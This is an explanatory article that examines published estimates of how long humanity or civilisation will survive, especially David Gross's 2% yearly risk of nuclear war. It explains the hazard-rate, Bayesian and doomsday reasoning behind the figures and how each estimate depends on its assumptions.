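# Humanity's Odds of Surviving to the Distant Future: What Physicists Claim and What the Estimates Assume

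## The claims, and how to read a survival probability

A small literature by physicists, astronomers and philosophers tries to estimate how long humanity will last before it goes extinct or civilisation collapses. The answers range from a few decades to several million years. One of the shortest comes from the theoretical physicist David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for a discovery about the force between quarks. In *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, a Live Science interview from April 2026, Ghose asked him whether physics would be closer to a unified theory of the forces of nature in fifty years. Gross answered that he spends part of his time telling people that "the chances of you living 50 [more] years are very small", because of the risk of nuclear war. He puts the chance of a nuclear war at about 2% a year, which he translated into about 35 years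 of remaining life, and he called this "a crude estimate".

Other researchers have reached gloomy figures by different methods. *Deforestation and world population sustainability* (Bologna and Aquino, 2020) gives a mathematical model of a growing population that uses up the world's forests. The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used only the age of the species, first in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), published in Nature, and then for a wider public in *A grim reckoning* (1997). The philosopher John Leslie took up an argument, which he credits to the cosmologist Brandon Carter, about where we stand in the order of all human births. Leslie gives a short version in *The end is nigh* (1996). Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, reasoned from the fact that astronomers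 have found no sign of other civilizations. The Cambridge cosmologist Martin Rees gave even odds in a 2003 book, and Yetman (2026) quotes the sentence in full in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*.

| Who | Estimate | Horizon | Event | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, speaking to Ghose | Chances of living that long "very small" | 50 years | Nuclear war | A yearly risk that accumulates |
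| Bologna and Aquino | Under 10% chance of avoiding the event | About 20 to 40 years | Catastrophic collapse of the population | A model of population, forests and technology |
| Rees, in Yetman | At best a 50% chance of survival | End of this century | End of "our present civilisation" | Personal judgement of the dangers of new technology |
| Leslie, building on Carter | 40% risk | 500 years | Extinction | A first guess of 5%, revised in the light of birth order |
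| Rahvar and Rouhani | Lifetime of at most about 5,000 years | The whole life of a technological civilisation | Dying out, or a fall to a pre-technological state | The silence of the sky |
| Gott | 5,100 to 7.8 million more years, at 95% | The whole future of the species | Extinction | The species' present age, seen at an ordinary moment |

### What a survival probability has to specify

These rows measure different things, so averaging them or ranking them by pessimism would be a mistake. A survival probability is the chance that a named thing still exists at a stated future date. Its meaning is definite only if four things are stated: what survives, what event would end it, the horizon (the date or span of time the probability refers to), and the information the probability is conditional on. Public statements usually include two of these, and the audience has to guess the others.

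A survival probability can refer to a person, a family, humanity or civilisation, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing. Gross has applied the same 2% to several of them. He spoke to Ghose first of "you" and later of humanity. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a 'theory of everything'*, he asked the interviewer about his two sons, aged 11 and six, and put their mean lifetime at about 35 years. By July, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), the phrase had become "the half-life of civilization is 34 years", meaning that the probability of survival falls to one half after 34 years. People, families and civilisations can end separately. For example, someone who is fifty today is unlikely to live another fifty years even if there is no war.

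The subtitle of Rees's book also broadened his claim. He gave "our present civilisation on Earth" odds "no better than fifty-fifty", but the book went on sale with the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. In a sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell (2003) remarked that the publishers clearly wanted to make readers' hair stand on end.

The event being estimated matters just as much. Extinction means the death of every human being. Collapse means a severe loss of population and organised society that some people survive. Extinction also ends civilisation, but a collapse may leave many millions alive, so over any given period the species is at least as likely to survive as its civilisation, and possibly far more likely. The species' odds could therefore be better than Rees's fifty-fifty, which is for civilisation. Bologna and Aquino's estimate covers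 both events. In their model the population climbs to a maximum, which they treat as the point of no return, and then drops fast, either to a low steady level or to zero. Their "less than 10%" is the chance of avoiding both outcomes, with no separate figure for extinction.

A horizon can be a fixed date or a span of years. Rees's is a fixed date, which was ninety-seven years away when he published his estimate and is seventy-four years away now. Lengthening the horizon can only lower a survival probability or leave it unchanged, since a civilisation that lasts until 2200 must also have lasted until 2100. To compare dangers over different horizons, analysts often use a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A newborn girl is unlikely to die at exactly eighty-nine, mainly because she will probably die at some other age. But a woman who has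 reached eighty-nine has a considerable risk of dying within the year, and that risk is the hazard rate at that age. Gross's 2% is a hazard rate for nuclear war. Treating it as a hazard rate for civilisation, or for the species, requires a further premise about what such a war would do.

A survival probability also depends on the information it assumes. Bologna and Aquino assume that deforestation and population growth continue at the rates they measured. The headline of Vice's *Theoretical Physicists Say 90% Chance of Societal Collapse Within Several Decades* has the event and the horizon right but omits this condition. *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability* (Aquino and Bologna, 2021) instead lets the population growth rate decline, as it has since the 1960s. With the numbers of people they think the Earth can realistically support, the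 chance of avoiding collapse stayed low. With the highest number they considered, it rose from 10–20% to more than 90%.

Some conditions are known facts, and others are assumptions made to allow a calculation. Rahvar and Rouhani suppose that every habitable Earth-like planet eventually produces a technological civilisation. If that is false, their limit of 5,000 years no longer applies, and they note that rarer civilisations could last longer without contradicting the lack of detected signals. Gott, by contrast, conditions on almost nothing. He recommends his method for cases without actuarial data, such as the human race, and grants that statistics on how long other people have lived would better predict your own lifespan. Two people who know different things can give the same event different probabilities without either making a mistake.

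### From "nuclear war" to "humankind"

The technology news site Slashdot summarized Gross's interview under the headline *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*. Gross had estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war. Getting from that estimate to the headline takes several steps, and each one changes the claim.

Gross told Scientific American that his figure for the lifetime of someone born today assumes that a nuclear war would kill them, which he called "a pretty safe assumption". Even if he is right, concluding that humankind would die out requires a much stronger assumption, because a war could kill most people, and so make any one person's death likely, while leaving survivors in places nobody targeted. In the same interview, Gross mentioned a "small" nuclear war that would kill "only" a few hundred million. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe,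 but the great majority of the world's people would survive it.

The last change is from a probability to a flat prediction. Live Science had written that humanity "likely" won't survive to see the forces unified, and Slashdot's version dropped the "likely". The editors aren't to blame for everything, though, because Gross himself moves freely between nuclear war, the death of an individual and the extinction of the species. He told Scientific American that in a global thermonuclear war "practically everything and everyone can just vanish in 24 hours", and he told Ghose that we hear from no other civilisations because they have killed themselves.

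### Bayes's theorem and the two urns

Leslie's row in the table contains two numbers, 5% and 40%, and the passage from one to the other uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for changing a probability when new evidence comes in. The prior is the probability you give a hypothesis before you take the evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability you give it afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

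P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The vertical bar means "given". The posterior, P(H | E), equals the prior, P(H), multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence across all hypotheses.

The standard illustration in this literature uses urns. *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi, 2009) takes its version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Two urns look identical. One holds 10 balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds 1,000 balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You toss a fair coin to choose an urn, draw a ball without looking, and get number 7. You then have to judge which urn it came from.

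- Small urn: prior 1/2, chance of drawing ball 7 is 1/10, product 0.05.
- Large urn: prior 1/2, chance of drawing ball 7 is 1/1,000, product 0.0005.
- Overall chance of ball 7: 0.05 + 0.0005 = 0.0505.

The posterior probability of the small urn is 0.05/0.0505, or about 99%, which leaves about 1% for the large urn. Drawing any other number up to 10 would give the same answer as drawing the 7. If you drew a number above 10, you would know for certain that you had the large urn.

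This calculation is often quicker in odds. A draw from the small urn is a hundred times as likely to produce ball 7 as a draw from the large one, so drawing ball 7 multiplies the odds on the small urn by a hundred, whatever they were before. Even odds, for example, become 100 to 1.

Leslie's figures can be converted to odds in the same way. A 5% risk of extinction within five centuries is odds of 1 to 19, and a 40% risk is odds of 2 to 3, so he multiplied the odds by about thirteen. In effect, he treated his own birth rank as about thirteen times as probable if humanity ends soon as if it does not. His book of the same year was slightly more optimistic. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, quotes him as putting the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which makes the factor about eight from the same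 starting point. The comparison with urns holds only if a birth rank behaves like the number on a ball drawn at random, and philosophers dispute that it does.

### A 95% interval and a forecast

Gott reads the 95% in his row as a forecast that our species has a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, and most people will read it that way too. In ordinary statistical usage, though, the 95% attached to a confidence interval is how often intervals calculated in the same way would contain the true value, over very many studies, if all the assumptions behind them were correct, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. Getting a probability for one particular interval requires a prior. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* counts confusing that probability with the 95% among the most common misreadings of confidence intervals.

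Suppose a statistician draws one ball and always announces that the urn holds at most twenty times the ball's number. With the large urn, this rule fails only for balls 1 to 49, so it succeeds in 951 draws out of 1,000. With the small urn, it never fails. The statistician can therefore claim at least 95% confidence without knowing anything about how the urn was chosen.

Ball 7 comes out, and the announcement is "at most 140 balls". If a fair coin chose the urn, the announcement has a 99% chance of being true, by the calculation above. But suppose the urn came at random from a warehouse that stocks 999 large urns for every small one. The prior odds on the small urn are 1 to 999, and drawing ball 7 multiplies them by 100, to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. The rule still succeeds in 95% of all draws from that warehouse, but in only about one in eleven of the draws that produce a 7, because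 all its failures occur on low numbers.

A forecast is a probability for a particular case, given what you know about it. The physicist Carlton Caves has pressed this point against Gott for years. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that a version of Gott's rule follows from the idea that we are not at a special moment, but denies that this version lets anyone predict the future of a thing whose age they already know. An upper bound is another kind of statement. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that their 5,000 years is a constraint, not a prediction, and that actual civilisations could destroy themselves much sooner.

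Both versions of the urn story used the same ball and the same arithmetic. The answer fell from 99% to 9% because one premise about the warehouse changed, and nobody can check that premise by looking at the ball. Each row of the table depends on premises of this kind. Which of them would change the result most if it were replaced with another that informed people also find reasonable?

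## A yearly risk and what it adds up to

Gross's estimate is the simplest in the table: a risk of 2% a year and a rule for compounding it, which he took from his own field. He told Scientific American that a nuclear war is like the radioactive decay of an atom, improbable in any short period but more and more likely to have happened as time passes. In his interview with Ghose, Gross recalled estimates of 1% a year from after the Cold War, when arms-control treaties were still in force. He doubled that figure because the treaties have since disappeared, there is a major war in Europe, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he told young scientists at Lindau what the result meant for them: "With a probability of one half, your lifespan has been significantly shortened."

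If a nuclear war would end civilisation, as Gross supposes, we can calculate exactly the odds of survival under a 2% yearly risk, whether or not 2% is the right figure.

### From 2% a year to 34 years

Call the hazard rate h. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, which here is 98%. To get through two years, civilisation has to survive the first and then, having survived it, the second, so the chance is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. Continuing in this way gives the survival probability at a horizon of t years:

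S(t) = (1 − h)^t.

With a 2% yearly risk, the formula gives a 64% chance of war within fifty years. Adding 2% fifty times would give 100%, but each year's risk matters only if war has not already happened. The common phrase that small risks "add up" is therefore slightly misleading.

Setting S(t) equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the half-life:

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − h) = 0.693 / 0.0202 ≈ 34.3 years.

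For small risks, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives roughly the number of years until the chance of survival falls to half. If the yearly risk is always h, the chance of surviving t − 1 years and then failing in year t is h(1 − h)^(t−1). Multiplying each t by its chance and adding the results gives a mean lifetime of 1/h, which is 50 years at a yearly risk of 2%.

The mean is longer than the half-life because a few long histories pull the average up. Half of the possible histories end within 34 years, but one in ten lasts more than 114 years. Gross's 35 years is the half-life. He used the correct term at Lindau, but called it the "expected lifetime" in one interview and the "mean lifetime" in another. A note by Live Science's editors explains the expected lifetime as an average, then says that the calculation resembles the one for a half-life.

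| Hazard rate | Half-life | Mean lifetime | Survival to 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 34 years | 50 years | 36% | 13% | 1.8% | 2 in a billion |
| 1% a year | 69 years | 100 years | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% a year | 693 years | 1,000 years | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

Gross's other figures are also half-lives. He gave 67 years for a 1% risk, close to the exact 69, and said that lowering the risk to 0.1% would give us "a few hundred years", which is, if anything, an underestimate.

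A true mean would be near Gross's 35 years if it also counted deaths from other causes. He was talking to a father about his sons, who would eventually die of something else. If a newborn would live to exactly 80 without a nuclear war, and any nuclear war would be fatal, the average age at death is about 40 at a 2% yearly risk of war. At 1% it is about 55, so 67 is too high an average for the newborn in Gross's own example.

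His wording is harder to defend than his arithmetic. He called the chances of living another 50 years "very small", but the model puts them at 36%. He used the same words for 100 years, where the model gives 13%. He called the chances for 200 years "infinitesimal", but the model gives 1.8%, which is close to the 2% yearly chance of war that he wants people to take seriously.

He also told Ghose, "You have about 35 years", but under a constant hazard rate the half-life doesn't shrink as the years pass. If 35 years go by without a war and the yearly risk is still 2%, the half-life from that point is again 34 years. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), a machine-learning paper that uses the statistics of lifetimes, calls this property "memory-less" and notes that only the constant hazard rate has it. A radioactive atom that has existed for a billion years is no closer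 to decaying than one made this morning. By the same logic, 81 years without a nuclear war do not make one overdue.

Stephen Hawking made the same argument over a much longer period. *Hawking: Humans at risk of lethal 'own goal'* (BBC News, January 2016) reports his answers to audience questions at his Reith Lectures, a yearly BBC radio series. He said that the chance of a disaster to the Earth in a given year may be quite low, but that over the next thousand or ten thousand years it becomes "a near certainty". He gave no yearly figure, but the formula can be used to calculate one. If "near certainty" means 95%, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.3% to reach it within a thousand years, or about 0.03% within ten thousand. At Gross's 2%, it takes about 148 years. So Hawking could be right even if the yearly risk is many times lower than Gross's estimate.

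Hawking was talking about a disaster to the planet, though, and he expected humanity to survive it by spreading to other worlds first. He added that self-sustaining colonies were at least a hundred years off and that we would have to be very careful until then. Gross does not account for colonies, and his time horizons are too short for them to help anyway.

### When nobody knows the rate

Physicists measure the decay rate of a radioactive element by watching an enormous number of identical atoms and counting how many decay. We have only one civilisation to observe, and it hasn't ended, so its yearly risk can't be measured the same way. In *The world needs you*, a report on the Lindau meeting, Konsevych (2026) quotes Gross as saying of the 34 years, "It could be even less than 34 years. It could be more."

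Overestimates and underestimates of the yearly risk do not cancel out, so the best guess at the yearly risk does not give the best guess at survival, and over long periods the difference is huge.

If you think the hazard rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1% a year, the average rate is 1.05%. But your probability that humanity survives is the average of the survival probabilities at the two rates, which differs from the survival probability at the average rate.

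| Horizon | Even odds on 2% and 0.1% | Constant 1.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 66% | 59% |
| 100 years | 52% | 35% |
| 200 years | 42% | 12% |
| 1,000 years | 18% | 0.003% |

Suppose there are a thousand civilisations, of which 500 run a 2% risk every year and 500 run a 0.1% risk. After 200 years, about 9 of the first group and 409 of the second are left. After 1,000 years, none of the first group and about 184 of the second are left. The average yearly risk among the survivors falls from 1.05% at the start to about 0.14% after 200 years because most of the riskier civilisations have died out, even though none became safer. Someone who doesn't know which group we are in should use the survival rate of the whole thousand as our chance of surviving.

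Economists use the same mathematics to value benefits centuries ahead. A discount factor shrinks with time as a survival probability does, with the interest rate in place of the hazard rate. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that if the future interest rate is uncertain, there is a well-defined sense in which the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate. Likewise, if the yearly risk is uncertain, nearly all of the estimated chance of surviving to the distant future comes from the lowest risk you take seriously, because the chances under higher risks have become negligible by comparison.

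A survival probability for the year 3000 therefore mostly reflects how likely you think it is that the world is fairly safe. At 1,000 years, the 18% in the table is almost exactly half of the 37% chance of survival at the low rate, because you gave that rate a probability of one half. If you give the low rate a 10% chance, survival falls to 3.7%. If you give it 1%, survival is 0.37%, which is still about two million times the figure for a certain 2% yearly risk. Evidence helps very little, since it would take many centuries of observation to tell a world with a 0.1% risk from one with a 0.05% risk.

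Gross's shorter horizons depend less on this, but still noticeably. A person who is 95% sure of his 2% yearly risk, and gives the other 5% to a risk of 0.1%, gets a survival probability of 5.8% at 200 years instead of 1.8%. Even odds on 1% and 3%, which average to Gross's figure, also raise the probability at 200 years, to 6.8%. At 50 years, the same even odds raise it only from 36% to 41%.

Two candidate rates are a simplification, and there is a neat formula for a whole spread of them. Write the constant rate as λ, so that survival is e^(−λt). (For small risks λ is practically the same as h. A yearly 2% corresponds to a λ of 0.0202.) Then describe your uncertainty about λ by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves on the positive numbers with two settings, α and β:

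f(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α).

Here Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The average rate is α/β, and a larger α means that you are surer of it. To get the survival probability, weight each e^(−λt) by the probability of its λ and integrate. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(β+t)λ), which leaves an integral of the same shape as before with β + t where β was, and so

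S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α.

The special case α = 1 appears in research on impatience. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* considers an animal that may lose its stored food, or a lender who may not be repaid, when the chance of loss per unit of time is unknown. Averaging over the possible hazard rates gives a survival probability of 1/(1 + kt), a result the review credits to Sozou. This is the formula above with α = 1 and k = 1/β.

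With an average rate of 2% and α = 1, β is 50. The chance of survival is then one half at 50 years, one fifth at 200 years and about 5% at 1,000 years. Setting α = 4 and β = 200 keeps the same average but assumes more confidence in it, and survival falls to 6% at 200 years and 0.08% at 1,000. Complete certainty that the rate is 2% gives Gross's numbers. With α = 1, the half-life is 50 years but the mean lifetime is infinite, because the few histories with a very low rate last long enough to make the average infinite. This is another reason to ask whether a speaker means the half-life or the mean lifetime.

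### When the rate changes

So far the true rate has stayed put, and only our ignorance of it has changed the sums. But the danger of nuclear war obviously does change. It was zero before anyone had nuclear weapons, and Gross's own figure has doubled since the 1990s. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the survival probability is

S(t) = exp(−total hazard up to t),

where the total hazard is the area under the curve of h(t). A constant 2% gives an area that grows for ever, and survival sinks towards zero. If the rate falls fast enough, the area stays finite however far ahead you look, and then there is a positive chance of never meeting the end at all.

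Take a risk that starts at 2% a year and halves every 20 years. The total hazard over all future time is 0.02 × 20 / ln 2, or 0.577, and e^(−0.577) is about 56%. The result depends heavily on the speed of the fall:

| A 2% yearly risk that halves every | Chance of never meeting the end |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 75% |
| 20 years | 56% |
| 50 years | 24% |
| 100 years | 6% |

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) works out the conditions under which anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, has a chance of lasting for ever. If the yearly chance of survival is constant and below 100%, the chance of lasting for ever is zero. For that chance to be positive, the yearly chance of survival has to approach 100% quickly enough. A yearly risk that falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of years elapsed, falls too slowly, but one that falls in proportion to 1/n raised to any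 power above one, even 1.01, falls fast enough.

The gamma formula with α = 1 behaves like the slower kind. For someone who doesn't know the true rate, the hazard after t uneventful years is 1/(50 + t). It falls from 2% to 1% after 50 years and to 0.1% after 950, and keeps falling for ever, but the probability of survival still approaches zero. The hazard falls only because that person grows more confident that the world is safe, and for humanity to last for ever the world itself has to get safer.

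The 56% chance of surviving for ever is not a literal forecast, because any risk that never goes away, however small, brings the long-run chance back to zero. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet. If a permanent risk of one in ten thousand a year is added to the falling risk, the chance of survival is still 51% at 1,000 years but 21% at 10,000. After a fall in risk like this one, the remaining danger would operate over thousands of years, whereas the danger Gross describes operates over decades.

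### The time of perils

Several of the people who worry most about human survival expect the risk to fall in something like this way. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a progression that many planets might go through, in which a species discovers science, quickly acquires the means to destroy itself, and then either learns to set limits and passes safely through "the time of perils" or perishes. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the hinge of history and thought humanity would get through its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, counting any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. Spread evenly over the years, that is a little more than 0.2% a year, or about a tenth of Gross's rate. Ord also thinks humanity can outgrow the danger.

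The philosopher David Thorstad is a careful critic of this view. He first set out his case in a 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and then in *High risk, low reward*, written for the journal Philosophy and Public Affairs. He studies how much good it does to reduce the risk of extinction, but his models also show how long humanity can expect to survive. The simplest assumes a constant risk r in every century, which gives an expected (1 − r)/r further centuries. That is four centuries if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%.

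The time-of-perils model assumes a high risk r per century for N centuries and a much lower risk afterwards. The chance of surviving the dangerous period is (1 − r)^N. With a 20% risk per century, that chance is 64% if the period lasts two centuries, 11% if it lasts ten, and about one in 70,000 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad illustrates this with two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year, and who can expect a long life if they survive. It makes sense for the first to do everything possible to get through the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

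At Gross's rate of 2% a year, the risk over a century is 87%, and the chance of surviving two centuries is 1.8%. For even odds of survival, the danger would have to end within 34 years. Sagan and Parfit hoped it would end within the next few centuries, but at 2% a year humanity would be very unlikely to last that long. Someone who accepts both Gross's rate and the usual timetable for the danger to end should be almost as gloomy as someone who thinks it will never end.

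Nobody knows when the perils would end, of course, and another way to model them is to give the world some chance each year of leaving them behind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a model of this kind to study the dangers of new biology, with a yearly extra risk that applies only while the dangerous period lasts. Apply it to Gross's 2% and assume that each year civilisation first has to survive and then has some chance q of reaching safety for good. The probability that it gets out before a war is

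(1 − h)q / (1 − (1 − h)(1 − q)),

which is close to q/(q + h). If the yearly chance of escape is also 2%, the odds of getting out are about even. If it is 1%, they are about one in three. What matters is the race between the two rates. The model also exposes a trap in forecasts. Imagine a forecaster, says the paper, who thinks that a pandemic is certain in every year of the dangerous period and that the period has a 90% chance of ending each year. That person's total risk over a century would hardly distinguish them from somebody who believed in a moderate danger that lasts. A single figure for the risk by 2100, like Ord's, doesn't tell you whether the risk is about to fall.

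### Why would the risk fall?

Thorstad's main objection is that people who rely on a lasting fall in risk have given few reasons for this strong empirical claim. They say that risk is high now because technology has given us new powers of destruction. Future technology will presumably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning seems to suggest that risk will rise. He considers three arguments for expecting it to fall.

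Sagan thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and that we would be safe once our wisdom caught up. Ord has developed this into a picture of humanity as a young person who will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds the argument short on detail, and where he can estimate a virtue's effect, it is too small. Unity, for example, would correct the mistake of a government that cares only about its own citizens and so undervalues the survival of everyone else. But for a country with 5% of the world's people, unity could make survival at most twenty times as important as it is now. Thorstad grants that this is a large increase but says it is still orders of magnitude less than the pessimists need. How much a government cares is only a loose guide to how much risk remains, since nobody knows how far a given effort reduces the danger. Still, it is fair to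 say that the argument from wisdom expresses a hope that risk will fall without explaining how that would happen.

Economic growth offers one way for the risk to fall. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in 2020 in which society divides its workers and researchers between producing goods and producing safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move resources into safety. Under certain conditions, the risk climbs for a while and then falls towards zero fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. The total hazard is then finite, as in the formula on the previous pages, and the model gives an economic reason for it. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available but has two doubts. First, consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas the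 dangers that worry most pessimists, such as engineered diseases, come from technology itself. Safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Second, the model describes what a society would do if it allocated its resources in the best way, but the whole world shares the benefits of safety, so each country would rather let the others pay for it.

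Settling other planets would work differently, by spreading the risk. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring, and Hawking's hopes rested on the same idea. A catastrophe on one planet would leave the others untouched, so the species would end only if separate disasters struck them all. Eubanks illustrates how strong this protection could be with data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing every year. Someone who adds one drive a year, stores them all separately and rebuilds any that fail has about a 29% chance of keeping the data for ever, but only if the drives fail independently.

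Thorstad doubts that the largest risks to different planets would be independent. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all risks combined. Most of the danger comes from people, and people who could release an engineered disease on Earth could probably carry it to Mars as well. Settling planets many light years apart might offer protection, because a catastrophe would take years to spread from one star to the next. But Thorstad expects settlement on that scale to take many millennia, and at Gross's risk of 2% a year, the chance of surviving even one millennium is about two in a billion.

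## How likely nuclear war is, and whether it would end humanity

Gross got his 2% by doubling an older figure of 1%. He told Scientific American that the 1% came from "serious experts during the 20th century", but did not name them. He told Ghose that his own figure is "not a rigorous estimate" and that he would like to have a solid one. Others have tried to estimate the risk by counting the years that have passed without a nuclear war, working out how often a crisis or false alarm might start one, or asking experts and practised forecasters. The first two methods can give figures close to 1% a year, but forecasters usually give lower ones.

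### Counting the quiet years

The quickest estimate uses Laplace's rule of succession, which calculates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki. If each year counts as a trial, the chance that a country will use one in the coming year is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

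The rule is Bayes's theorem with a prior that treats every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally probable. If the yearly risk is p, the probability of 81 quiet years is (1 − p)^81. The quiet years are therefore strong evidence against high values of p but almost none against low ones, and the average risk after taking them into account is 1/83.

That prior is hard to believe because it implies that in August 1945 the chance of another nuclear war within a year was one half. If you count in months and treat every possible monthly risk as equally probable, the chance for that first year rises to 92%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, by Sevilla and Erdil, offers a corrected formula for events that can happen at any time. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay that uses nuclear war as an example, offers a simpler fix. It adds a number M to the bottom of the fraction,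 chosen so that 1/M is a sensible guess for the first year's risk. With the same 81 years of data, setting M to 50 lowers today's estimated risk from 1.2% to 0.75%, and setting it to 1,000 lowers the estimate to 0.09%.

Those 81 years without nuclear war are weaker evidence of a low risk than they seem. At a risk of 10% a year, the chance of getting through all of them would be about one in 5,000, so we can safely reject that figure. The chance is 19% at a risk of 2%, 44% at 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. Getting through them is therefore about five times as likely at 0.1% as at Gross's 2%, which is not enough to change a firm opinion either way.

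You could also count 1945 as a year with a nuclear war, which gives 2/84, or 2.4%. But then the count starts in 1945 because of the very war it includes. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) also doubt that we can learn much about today from that case. Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have influenced its decisions.

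### Crises and false alarms

The best-known argument for 1% a year comes from Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and cryptographer. In *An existential discussion*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) debate whether to put a number on the risk, with Hellman in favour. He reaches 1% by ruling out figures that are too high or too low. At 10% a year, we would have needed extraordinary luck to get through sixty years of nuclear deterrence. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war, and in that time he would expect about ten crises on the scale of Cuba in 1962 and a hundred smaller ones. He finds this too optimistic. That leaves 1%, by which he means anything from roughly 0.3% to 3%.

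The years without nuclear war support his upper limit. His lower limit depends on how dangerous a crisis like Cuba is, and the people who managed that one disagreed widely. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) collects their views. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, thought there was no real risk of one. If such a crisis comes once in fifty years, Kennedy's odds give a yearly risk of 0.7% to 1%, and Bundy's give 0.02%. An estimate of 1% reached this way therefore relies on Kennedy's odds and assumes that the war he feared would have been nuclear.

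Hellman had earlier tried to build the figure up from its parts. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he looked only at wars that might begin with a crisis over Cuba and estimated three numbers:

- Events that could set off such a crisis happen at a rate of 6% a year, or three in fifty years.
- A third of them lead to a major crisis.
- Between 10% and 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.

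Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of nuclear use of 0.2% to 1%. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) adds a fourth step, from the first use to a full-scale war, and puts the yearly risk of such a war at 0.02% to 0.5%. Hellman compares this to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a yearly chance of catastrophic failure below 0.0001%. He regards the range as a lower bound because it leaves out every route to war except Cuba.

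Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated a different part of the danger, the chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it has mistaken something harmless for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to work out how a complex system might fail. You multiply probabilities where several things must all go wrong, and add rates where any one failure is enough.

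In the American system, operators check any first sign of an attack. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, officers hold a threat assessment conference, and if they are confident, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide. Between 1977 and 1983, alarms that led to a check occurred 43 to 255 times a year. Alarms that led to a conference occurred twice a year in three of those years and not at all in the other four. Barrett and colleagues combined these counts with estimates of how often crises arise and how long leaders have to decide, and ran 10,000 simulations with different values. The median risk of war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%. The middle 90% of the results ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%.

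The mean matches Gross's figure but doesn't independently support it. The calculation needs the probability that officers take an ordinary false alarm all the way to the president and the probability that the president then launches, and history offers almost no evidence about either. For both, Barrett and colleagues used the same uniform prior that lies behind Laplace's rule. They point out that fewer false alarms lower the estimated risk by less than you would expect, because each alarm that passes without a launch is also evidence that people are careful.

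They advise readers to rely more on the ranges and overall trends than on particular values, and the model seems more useful for comparing precautions. In the model, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders longer to decide.

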